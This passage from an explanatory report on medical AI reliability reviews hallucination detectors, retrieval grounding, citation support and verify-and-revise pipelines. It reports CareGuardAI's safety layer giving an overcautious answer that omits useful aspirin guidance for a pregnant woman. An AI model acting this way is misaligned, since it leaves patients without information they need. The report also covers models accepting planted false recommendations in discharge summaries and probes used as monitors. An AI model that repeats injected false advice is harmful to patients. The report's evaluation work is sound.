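
### Benchmarks that give away the answer

A detector can also score well because the test contains a clue that would be missing in real use. Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such clues in PARALLAX, which compares 22 detection methods on six question sets. Four of the sets, including the medical set MedHallu, pair each question with a correct and a hallucinated answer, and both appear in the model's prompt.

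A baseline that measures only how similar the texts of the answers are, using nothing from inside the model, shows how much the wording alone gives away. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval (a widely used general-knowledge set), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA (a set about common misconceptions).

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, uses changes in activations from one layer to another. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, but the wording alone gave 0.98, so the probe may have learned nothing about hallucination. When they repeated the test with answers that the model wrote freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

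The other two sets use freely written answers that people or software judged afterwards. In RAGTruth, the model answers from passages it receives, and experts mark what the passages don't support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on this set, which is close to guessing, but their results table contains two exceptions, 0.39 and 0.78. The method that scored 0.78 measures how much activations vary between repeated answers.

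Probes did much better on the other set, HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across 12 models. But the wording baseline had an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench, so the wording of this set may contain clues too.

These results are less comprehensive than "22 methods and 12 models" suggests. Only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all 22 methods, while the other 11 models were tested with a few methods on two of the sets. Some of the tables also disagree. One gives DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu as 0.55, and another gives it as 0.89. The ranking of the detectors is therefore uncertain. The HaluEval result is easier to trust because anyone can check it from the benchmark's text.

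Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, report another high score on HaluEval, an AUROC of 0.977, for a classifier that reads the text of an answer and its source. They argue that the classifier doesn't depend on surface patterns, because its F1 score on summaries, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell by 24% when they removed the source. The drop shows that the classifier uses the source when it judges summaries, but not how much of the remaining performance comes from wording.

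The Berkeley study avoids this leak because its models answered the questions themselves. Any shortcut in its pooled scores would come from the question set.

### Trivial and dangerous errors

AUROC gives every wrong answer the same weight, however much harm it could do. In the five-answer example from the previous section, the two wrong answers scored 0.9 and 0.4. Suppose one gives the wrong year for a clinical trial and the other recommends a tenfold overdose. The AUROC is 5/6 whichever of them scored higher. But a threshold of 0.45 catches only the answer that scored 0.9, so the detector misses the overdose if that answer scored 0.4.

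Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, measured how many hallucinations could affect a patient's treatment. They put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, in May and June 2026. Of the 500 answers, 449 contained a hallucination, most often a citation that the researchers' software couldn't verify. Only 65 contained a clinically consequential error, such as a description of a treatment protocol that doesn't exist. Across the models, 73% to 100% of answers contained a hallucination, but only 10% to 16% contained a clinically consequential one.

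A detector that missed all 65 consequential hallucinated answers but flagged the other 384 would have a sensitivity of 86%. Training could make a detector more likely to miss the consequential ones, because most of its examples of "wrong" answers would be bad citations.

The proportions depend on Allaf and Ozcan's choices. They defined the severity levels themselves, and 45 of the 100 questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent type of brace, to test whether the models would accept it as real. Only 5 of the 275 answers to the other questions had consequential errors. Hallucinated answers outnumbered consequential ones by about seven to one under the main definition, and the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 7.9 to one across the six definitions they tried.

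One remedy is to weight errors by the harm they could do. If a consequential error counts ten times as much as any other, the detector in the example has a weighted sensitivity of 384 / (384 + 650), or 37%. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and clinicians would have to agree on a better one. For endoscopy, Lawal and colleagues suggest that errors about polyps or the edges of removed tissue matter more than misnamed landmarks because doctors act on them directly, but their AUROCs weight all of these errors equally.

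Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scores how risky an answer would be if someone acted on it:

risk score = Σ (weight of each listed phrase that appears) / (1 + log(1 + length))

The list includes doses, instructions to stop a drug and advice not to seek care, and more dangerous phrases have higher weights. Dividing by a function of answer length stops long answers from scoring high just because they are long. Doshi tested the score on 200 artificial patient questions, mainly with three sizes of FLAN-T5, an old and small family of models. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and the middle-sized one in 2.5%.

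The score does not depend on whether the advice is right, so "go to the emergency room" counts as risky even for a patient having a heart attack. It could still be useful alongside a detector, because a doubtful answer that tells a patient to change a dose needs checking sooner than one about the history of a drug.

Weighting can't help with errors that were never labelled. An answer that leaves out an urgent referral may contain no false statement for a detector trained on hallucinations to flag. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test of primary-care advice.

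### Detecting an error and correcting it

If a probe can find the pattern of activity that accompanies wrong answers, changing that pattern might correct the answer. Researchers test this by steering, which means altering some of the model's activations while it produces an answer, and then checking whether the answer improves.

Vankadaru and colleagues tried steering three targets: the neurons that contributed most to their layer's output, the main direction in which activations varied, and the difference between average activations for wrong and right answers. As controls, they steered random neurons and unrelated directions, or set the steering strength to zero. They worked out the directions on one part of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%.

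Steering the selected neurons changed the models' outputs by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Stronger steering didn't make correct answers more likely. Targeted steering didn't differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

One possible reason is that the information is spread over many neurons, so altering a few may leave most of the pattern in place. For Llama-3.1, a probe that used 500 random neurons from the best layer had an AUROC of 0.859, almost the same as the 0.863 for the best selection. The model also may not use this pattern to choose its answer. Steering works only if the activations it changes help cause errors, even though a probe can detect errors from correlation alone.

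The null result has limits. Vankadaru and colleagues steered single layers and restricted the length of the answers, so steering several layers at once might still work. Some of the comparisons also had very few errors to correct. Llama-3.1 got 89 questions wrong in PubMedQA-artificial, which leaves about 18 in a 20% test split. But steering showed no benefit on the exam sets either, and those had many more errors.

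Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had slightly more success with a different task. They tested the model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 case descriptions and patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. The model recognised 65 of the hazards, while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 15. A method they tried on another model corrected 17 misses but made 25 correct answers wrong, which was no better than random changes.

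The contrast between the probe and the model's answers is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The software that read the answers missed some warnings, and a better version raised the measured share of hazards the model recognised from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have benefited from the pooling of two sets of cases, because hazards made up 66% of the cases written by a physician but only 6% of the real patient messages. A score based only on which set a case came from would have had an AUROC of about 0.83.

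### Ranking answers for review

A detector that can't correct answers can still help people choose which ones to check. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks answers, and a good ranking is useful when there are too many to check them all. At Llama-3.1's base rate of 20.8%, the 178 highest-scoring answers out of 1,000 contain 104 errors, while a random 178 would contain about 37. If the base rate were 2% and the probe performed as before, the top 102 answers would contain 10 of the 20 errors, while a random 102 would contain about 2. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe this way, as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

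A system can also abstain, as the radiology filter described earlier did with high-entropy answers. If Llama-3.1 withheld every answer its probe flags at 80% sensitivity, the error rate among the remaining answers would fall from 20.8% to 6.4%, but it would also withhold 187 correct answers for every 1,000 questions. A doctor can look the question up elsewhere, but a patient who gets no answer about chest pain might wait when they should call an ambulance.

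Medicine already has standards for prediction models that could also apply to detectors. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to such models in cancer care, recommends that a model be tested on independent data, be well calibrated and show a net benefit over existing practice before clinical use.

Scores are calibrated when they are correct as probabilities, so that about 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong. The Berkeley probes were well calibrated on their own mixture of questions, with average errors of 2 to 4 percentage points, but they wouldn't stay that way if the base rate changed. If Llama-3.1's base rate fell from 20.8% to 2% and nothing else about the scores changed, an answer with a score of 0.5 would have only about a 7% chance of being wrong. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* found poor calibration and low sensitivity for the rarer outcome in models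 built on real clinical data, weaknesses that AUROC can hide.

Net benefit puts missed errors and false alarms on the same scale. Suppose that catching one error is worth w unnecessary checks. The net benefit is then the number of errors caught minus the number of false alarms divided by w. Checking nothing gives 0. For 1,000 answers with a 2% base rate, and assuming that a reader notices every error in the answers they check, the results are:

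| Checks that one caught error is worth (w) | Check flagged answers | Check every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7 | −78 |
| 50 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 15 | 17 |

The detector is worth using at w = 50, but at w = 10 the checking it requires outweighs the value of the errors it catches. Once a caught error is worth more than about 187 checks, reading every answer is better than relying on the detector, because the four missed errors matter more than the time saved. The detector could therefore be suitable for general health information but not for chemotherapy doses.

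The detector results described so far come from benchmarks, not clinics. A convincing trial would fix the threshold in advance and run the detector on the answers that a particular hospital's staff or patients actually receive. It would count the errors by severity, and would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged answers to find out what the detector missed. In the example with a 2% base rate, only about 1 in 190 unflagged answers is wrong, so reviewers would have to read roughly 1,900 of them to find ten missed errors.

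## Does giving the model medical sources make its answers reliable?

Retrieval grounding, which researchers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives a model medical passages to answer from, such as a guideline or drug label that has changed since the model was trained. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, works this way. Its makers promise answers "grounded in the latest research, complete with references", according to Martyniuk and McNeil's product review *OpenEvidence* (2026).

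### From question to cited answer

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a large expert evaluation of retrieval, used 200 questions. One was "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, and the answer looks easy to find in a reference work.

Before anyone asks a question, developers choose the documents and split them into passages, often of about 1,000 characters. A split can separate a dose from the warning that limits it. For example, one passage may give the usual dose of ibuprofen while the next has the advice for people with kidney disease. A search can also return an outdated guideline if no one removed it when a new one replaced it.

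Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. These vectors form the index. When the patient's question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Older keyword methods, such as BM25, rank passages by the words they share with the question and give rare words more weight. A keyword search for "Advil" would miss a passage that uses only the name ibuprofen.

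Some systems combine the two rankings. In reciprocal rank fusion, a passage at position r in a list gets 1 / (60 + r) points, and the system adds the passage's points from both lists. A passage ranked third on both lists gets 0.0317, slightly more than a passage ranked first on one list and tenth on the other (0.0307).

The search may still miss the right passage. In the expert evaluation, the search for "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" returned text about a comic-book character and a 1992 film, both called Poison Ivy. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, then described the character instead of the plant.

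The language model receives the top results and has to work out which are relevant to the question. For the Advil question, several retrieved studies treated 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults. These studies tested the drug's safety or compared versions of it, so they don't show what is safest for a particular patient when nobody has asked about the patient's age, kidney function or other medicines.

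Finally, the model writes the answer and cites its passages. GPT-4o answered that 400 mg is the safest dose, which Kim and colleagues judged an overstatement. The passages may all have been accurate, but the model presented a standard trial dose as the safest dose for anyone.

### What retrieval adds in medical tests

Half of the 200 questions came from patients, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers. Each question had a list of "must-have" statements taken from a reference answer. Eighteen medical experts checked whether the 16 passages retrieved for each question supported these statements, which passages the models cited, and whether the answers were correct and complete. They made 80,502 judgments.

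Only 22% of the passages were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 was. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages per question and only 1.8 relevant ones. The answers got slightly worse with retrieval:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
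| Statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o gave 136 out of 200 answers without a factual error on its own and 124 out of 200 with retrieval. Chance could explain the difference, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true. The study is therefore better evidence that this form of retrieval didn't help than that it did harm.

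Retrieval seemed to help when it found the right passage and the model cited it. In those cases, GPT-4o's coverage of must-have statements rose from 68.2% to 71.7%, and Llama's rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval, because it counts only cases where the model used the passage. When no passage supported a must-have statement, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, perhaps because the irrelevant passages led it to omit things it would otherwise have included.

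The researchers improved the results by training a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages and by having the model draft an answer, which then served as the search query. Together, these changes raised Llama's score on MedMCQA, the entrance-exam questions described earlier, from 52.8% to as much as 64.8%. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on a harder set, but nothing on three sets where it already answered 86% to 93% of questions correctly. All of these gains are the best of six settings for the number of passages, so a hospital that had to choose a setting in advance might gain less.

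Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) also found small effects in a broader comparison, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, which tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four collections of text. They scored open-ended answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched a reference answer. Retrieval raised the average score by at most 1.2 points, even with the best collection for each model. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and 80.9% with abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

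Passages from Yahoo Answers, where anyone could post, helped about as much as passages from medical textbooks. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of what they retrieve. For the open-ended questions, the measure may instead be too crude to show a difference, since a correct answer in different words gets a low score. Scores also depend heavily on test conditions. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1 8B got 80.8% on MedMCQA in this study but 52.8% in the one by Kim and colleagues.

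Exam questions may be a poor test of retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that giving a 4-billion-parameter model textbook passages did not significantly improve its score, while switching to a version trained on medical material raised it by 6.8 points. One possible explanation in the paper is that exam questions mostly require combining findings rather than looking up a fact. Retrieval should help more when the model lacks the fact it needs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the largest gains on BioASQ, a set of expert questions about the research literature, where PubMed abstracts raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 21.7 to 27.4.

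None of these comparisons included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, and search methods have also improved. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model read summaries of guideline sections and chose the ones that fitted the question. This method found the right section more often than keyword or vector search did, and it returned fewer sections.

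### Whether the source exists and supports the sentence

*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a reader needs to know three separate things about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim it is attached to, and whether it is adequate for the reader's own situation. A numbered reference after a sentence looks like proof even when the reader knows none of these.

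Retrieval largely prevents invented sources, because the system can link to documents it has fetched. In an early test described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, four of five models gave a significant proportion of web addresses that didn't work. The fifth searched the web first and didn't have this problem. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the sources supported the answers.

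Citations that a model produces from memory are much less reliable. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, the models sometimes cited sources that weren't among the retrieved passages, and the researchers couldn't trace 13% of these for GPT-4o and 77% for Llama. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a test of GPT-5 on orthopaedic exam questions, found fabricated or misrepresented references in 29 of 88 answers, or 33%. The sample contained all 44 of the model's wrong answers but only 44 of its 159 right ones, and adjusting for that gives about 23% for the whole exam. References were bad in half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, so bad references are a useful warning sign, but their absence doesn't show that an answer is right.

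*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known test of whether a model's sources support its statements. The test checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

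Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁵). A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

Newer models still have trouble with this, though in a milder form. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions that another model had written from those guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked that the quotation was in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. These are the results for four of the models, as shares of all their claims:

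| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations supported part of the claim but not every detail, so its low figure doesn't mean that most of its claims were false. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotations in the sections the model had already read, and found full support for another 316 of its 658 claims. Most often, then, the model had read the evidence but quoted too little of it.

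A model's conclusion can also match an expert's even when nobody can find evidence for it. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 read reports of 97 trials of mental health programmes and judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its results. Software then retrieved the five passages from the trial report that best matched each judgment, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported it. The passages supported only 60% to 65% of each model's judgments, with GPT-5 highest at 64.3%.

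The models still usually agreed with human reviewers about the direction of a judgment. Agreement was 90% to 98% according to the abstract, but the results table includes values as low as 78% for one type of flaw. GPT-5's overall verdict matched the reviewers' for every trial, even though the passages supported only about 63% of its verdicts.

The 60% to 65% figure does not measure how often medical advice is wrong. The software probably missed the relevant passages for some of the judgments marked "unsupported", because the share with support rose when it retrieved five passages instead of one or three. A correct judgment that a report omits something is also hard to support with a quotation. Liang and colleagues used a single review of trials in low- and middle-income countries, and one of the models they tested also served as the judge.

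### Whether the conclusion fits the patient

A cited source can be real and support the sentence, yet not apply to the patient. One exam-style case in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues included a level of 28 ng/mL for the hormone prolactin. GPT-4o called this normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage gave 25 as the upper limit. A reader who followed the citation would find that limit in the source and would need to know that it didn't apply to this case.

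The physician Ashoo (2026) notes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that a model can also summarise several studies accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them together. Looking up a citation is fairly quick, but checking whether a study excluded patients like the one being treated takes much longer. Checking the overall conclusion may mean reading all the studies and weighing them again.

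The right answer can also depend on the country. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and told it where they worked. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers to the US searches matched management guidelines better than the other answers did. The raters also wrote the study and made only 80 evaluations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The problem is still plausible, because an answer can cite a US guideline correctly and recommend a test that the local hospital doesn't offer.

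### False statements in the source

Grounding a model's answers in a source makes them reliable only if the source is right. If it isn't, a model that follows it will repeat the error, and checking the answer against the same source won't catch it. The false summary in the London patient's record could have become such a source for the next tool that read the file.

In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how models handle false medical text. They used real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short physician-written scenarios, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the New York hospital group Mount Sinai's own account. One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. In *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You*, Bunch (2026)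 reports that another false tip was to dissolve the laxative MiraLAX in hot water to "activate" it, and that more than half of the models accepted such advice.

Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted the planted advice in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge summary, but accepted only 8.9% of the Reddit myths. The rate across all three kinds of text was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Science-Based Medicine explains that the prompts asked the models to look for false content, so a model that was simply summarising the document might do worse.

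Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models' answers more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% for discharge summaries and 8.9% for Reddit posts is weak evidence for that, because the two sources contained different claims. Many Reddit myths are well known, and a model may have been trained on text debunking them, whereas advice to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test is new and sounds harmless. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the scenarios, although physicians had written those too.

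In a better test of wording, the researchers also presented the same claim in different ways. The models were more likely to accept a claim when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but adding that many people supported it lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. Wording therefore affects whether models accept a claim, even if it doesn't explain the whole gap.

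The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3 and small medical models. (Mount Sinai's account mentions only nine.) GPT-4o accepted the fewest false claims, at 10.6%, while the worst model accepted more than 60%. The medical models usually did worse than the general-purpose ones. The study predates the leading models of December 2026, which may accept fewer false claims. A journal comment republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center adds that the study didn't examine effects on patients or on their trust in the tools.

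A model may also have no way to tell that a source is false. A well-trained model could flag a source that recommends cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus, because that advice contradicts medical knowledge. But a wrong allergy or someone else's diagnosis in a patient's record looks normal, and only another record or the patient can show that it is wrong.

### Current information and a trail to check

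Retrieval can supply information that didn't exist when the model was trained. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. A developer can add a new drug label or guideline to the index and remove the old one without retraining the model. Exam questions hardly test this advantage, because most of their answers have been in textbooks for years.

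Retrieval also gives readers something specific to check. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested models without retrieval on 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave references by author and year. One reference in this form, "Wolfe et al., 2016", matches more than 600 papers in PubMed. Finding the right paper takes an estimated two to five minutes per claim. An exact quotation with a link to its section takes seconds to read, although it may cover only part of the claim.

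Developers can train models to cite more faithfully. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared a model trained only to reach the right answer with one also trained to cite evidence that supports its claims. Two physicians checked 150 cited claims from each model and found no support for 29.9% of the first model's claims and 5.2% of the second's. By design, the sample included extra claims that looked fabricated, so neither figure is a normal error rate.

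Patients can't tell what an answer leaves out by checking its citations. In the expert evaluation, the 16 passages together supported only 33% of the must-have statements, so a patient who read all 16 would still have found no evidence for most of what a complete answer needed.

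## What does checking each claim against a source achieve, and who checks the checker?

Claim-level verification compares each claim in a finished answer with a source. Some systems, called verify-and-revise pipelines, also rewrite the claims that fail. A language model usually makes the comparison, so the check can be wrong too.

The most detailed examination of how often the checker is wrong dates from November 2026. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a pipeline around four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), then reviewed every claim the pipeline had flagged in its first round of checking.

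### One threshold through five stages

One claim in the study concerned atrial high-rate episodes, which are bursts of fast activity in the heart's upper chambers that a pacemaker records. The guideline counts an episode from 170 beats per minute, but GPT-5.4 wrote 175. The pipeline should deal with this in five stages:

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences. Its instructions ask for specific thresholds and forbid hedging, because a vague sentence is hard to check. One of the sentences contains the 175.
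2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into claims that state one fact each. It labels each claim as either a guideline fact or a statement about the particular patient. The threshold is a guideline fact.
3. A search fetches the five guideline passages most similar to the claim. If it works, one of them gives the definition.
4. GPT-4.1-mini compares the claim with the passages and marks it as supported, refuted or unverifiable, with a one-sentence reason. The passage says 170, so the right verdict is "refuted".
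5. GPT-5.4 receives the refuted claim and the reason, changes 175 to 170 and leaves the rest alone. The pipeline then splits and checks the new answer, and allows up to three rounds of rewriting.

In the study, the fourth stage failed. The verifier accepted the figure of 175 in both answers where it appeared. Either the search missed the right passage or GPT-4.1-mini failed to detect a difference of five beats. An internist later found the error while reviewing 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts.

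### Half of the flags were false alarms

Masimov and colleagues used 160 questions, 100 of them about patients from published case reports. They generated three separate answers to each question and checked every answer with four versions of the passage search, which produced 1,920 final answers. In the first round of checking, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The researchers classified all of them, and the internist, a co-author, reviewed every claim they had marked as a true hallucination.

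| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (a true hallucination) | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline text doesn't contradict it | 50 |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Overall, 47% of the verifier's flags were true hallucinations, ranging from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four searches. Counting every flag as a hallucination would therefore give about twice the number the verifier correctly identified. The best search looked only in the guideline section the researchers had used to write the question, so a doctor using it would have to specify the section.

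This count slightly understates the verifier's precision, because a claim from an older edition may be out of date, and a doctor would want to know that. If the 37 claims from other editions count as errors, precision rises to 53%.

Many of the 284 true hallucinations were repeats, and grouping them left 59 distinct errors. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers, such as doses or cut-offs. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for instance by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six were citations to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the cited information. Most of the errors were therefore small changes to otherwise correct sentences, which are hard for readers, and evidently for a small model, to notice.

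An oncology pipeline raised fewer false alarms. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o draft each answer from guideline passages, split it into a median of seven facts, and judge each fact against newly retrieved passages. Medical raters agreed with 66% to 100% of the pipeline's flags, depending on the question set. It caught 78% of the false statements on the set the researchers had used to tune it, but only 46% to 52% on three other sets.

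Changing the prompts shifted the balance between sensitivity and precision, much as changing a detector's threshold does. When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompts, sensitivity rose from 44% to 78% and precision fell from 95% to 61%. They preferred the higher sensitivity because a later step could still dismiss false alarms.

The abstract of the oncology study also reports an 80% detection rate for hallucinations, which the study counts separately from other inaccuracies. MedGemma, a medical model, achieved that rate on the tuning set. GPT-4o caught 50% of hallucinations in the same set, 38% in the test set and 25% in real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Only 1% or 2% of the statements in each set were hallucinations, so each percentage is based on a handful of them.

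### How a check can miss most errors and leave few behind

On average, a single run of the ESC pipeline flagged between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the search. An estimated 3.2% of the claims it accepted were wrong. That share is low even though the pipeline missed most of the errors, because most of the claims were right before anyone checked them.

The estimate comes from the internist's blind review, which found five errors in 100 accepted claims. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed, and correcting for this gives 3.2%. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 452 errors. The full table then looks roughly like this, with only true hallucinations counted as wrong among the flagged claims:

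| | Wrong claims | Right claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 |
| Accepted | about 452 | about 13,822 |

The verifier caught 284 of about 736 wrong claims, or 39%. About 4.9% of all claims were wrong before the check, compared with 3.2% of the claims the verifier accepted. The low error rate is therefore due much more to GPT-5.4, which got about 95% of its claims right, than to the verifier. These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.2% error rate runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, so the verifier could have caught anywhere from about 23% to 75% of the wrong claims.

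The published single-run sensitivity has two further problems, which bias it in opposite directions. The list of 59 errors contains only those that the pipeline flagged at least once, so it leaves out errors that every run missed, which makes the sensitivity look too high. But each run also started from a new answer, and GPT-5.4 may not have made a given error every time. Some apparent misses may therefore be runs where the error was absent, which would make the sensitivity look too low.

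Masimov and colleagues recommend running the pipeline three times, because the three runs together flagged 71% to 80% of the known errors. Each run costs only about $0.017. But the three runs covered three different answers, so part of the gain comes from having more errors to find. A doctor checking a single answer can expect a smaller improvement.

Repeating the check on the same answer helped show which flags were more reliable. Claims that the verifier flagged in all four searches were true hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims it flagged in only one.

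### What rewriting fixes and what it breaks

Of the 59 distinct errors, 38 were corrected in the final answers, eight became weaker but defensible statements, and four turned into different errors. The other nine stayed wrong or had mixed results.

Rewriting did more damage to claims that had been right. The verifier wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. In these cases GPT-5.4 had instructions to fix a correct claim. It could leave the claim alone, weaken it until the verifier no longer refuted it, or replace a correct number with a wrong one.

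After the last round, 76 flagged claims remained in the answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were wrong. The correction process had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

The study's headline figure of 1.7% comes from the 32 of 1,920 answers that contained the 49 errors. It counts only errors that the verifier was still flagging at the end, so it excludes the accepted 175. The estimated 452 accepted errors would affect about 24% of the answers if each were in a different answer, or about 8% if each affected answer contained three. The real share of answers with an error is therefore probably several times higher than 1.7%.

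The claim that the pipeline cut hallucinations "by roughly an order of magnitude" compares 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end. Counting claims both times gives a drop from 284 to 49, a factor of about six. Both figures also leave out errors that the verifier accepted. In 85% to 95% of cases the process ended with no refuted claims, but the verifier could have accepted false claims in those cases too.

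In the oncology study, rewriting improved 20 of the 40 answers about tumour-board cases and made three worse. On the 60 test questions, which were taken directly from the guidelines, it improved six answers and made none worse. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

Larger models did as well or better with self-refine, which takes less computation than fact-checking. In self-refine, the model criticises and revises its own answer without checking each claim against a source. On AMEGA, a test of how well answers follow guidelines, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points with self-refine and 1.1 with fact-checking, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about the same with each. Only small models clearly did better with fact-checking. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, gained 4.4 points with fact-checking and 0.8 with self-refine. Fact-checking also links each claim to a passage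 that a reader can check.

A safeguard can also remove correct information. In *CareGuardAI*, Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) describe a system for answering patients' questions. One model classifies the question and may ask about details such as pregnancy or the severity of symptoms. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under safety instructions, and a small Llama model rates its clinical risk and hallucination risk, each from 1 to 5. The system releases the answer if both ratings are 2 or lower. Otherwise it tries again, up to three times, and blocks the answer if the ratings are still too high.

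In Nasarian and colleagues' main example, a woman six months pregnant asked whether she could take aspirin. Without the CareGuardAI safeguard, GPT-4o-mini told her to ask her healthcare provider, and added that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia but that higher doses are usually unsuitable. Nasarian and colleagues treat this as a high-risk answer that prescribes medication. CareGuardAI's version said that aspirin is sometimes used in specific circumstances and told her to ask her obstetrician or midwife. But the guidance they cite recommends low-dose aspirin for women at high risk of pre-eclampsia, so the safer-looking answer left out a fact that could matter to her. They acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

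### Checking against a patient's record or a database

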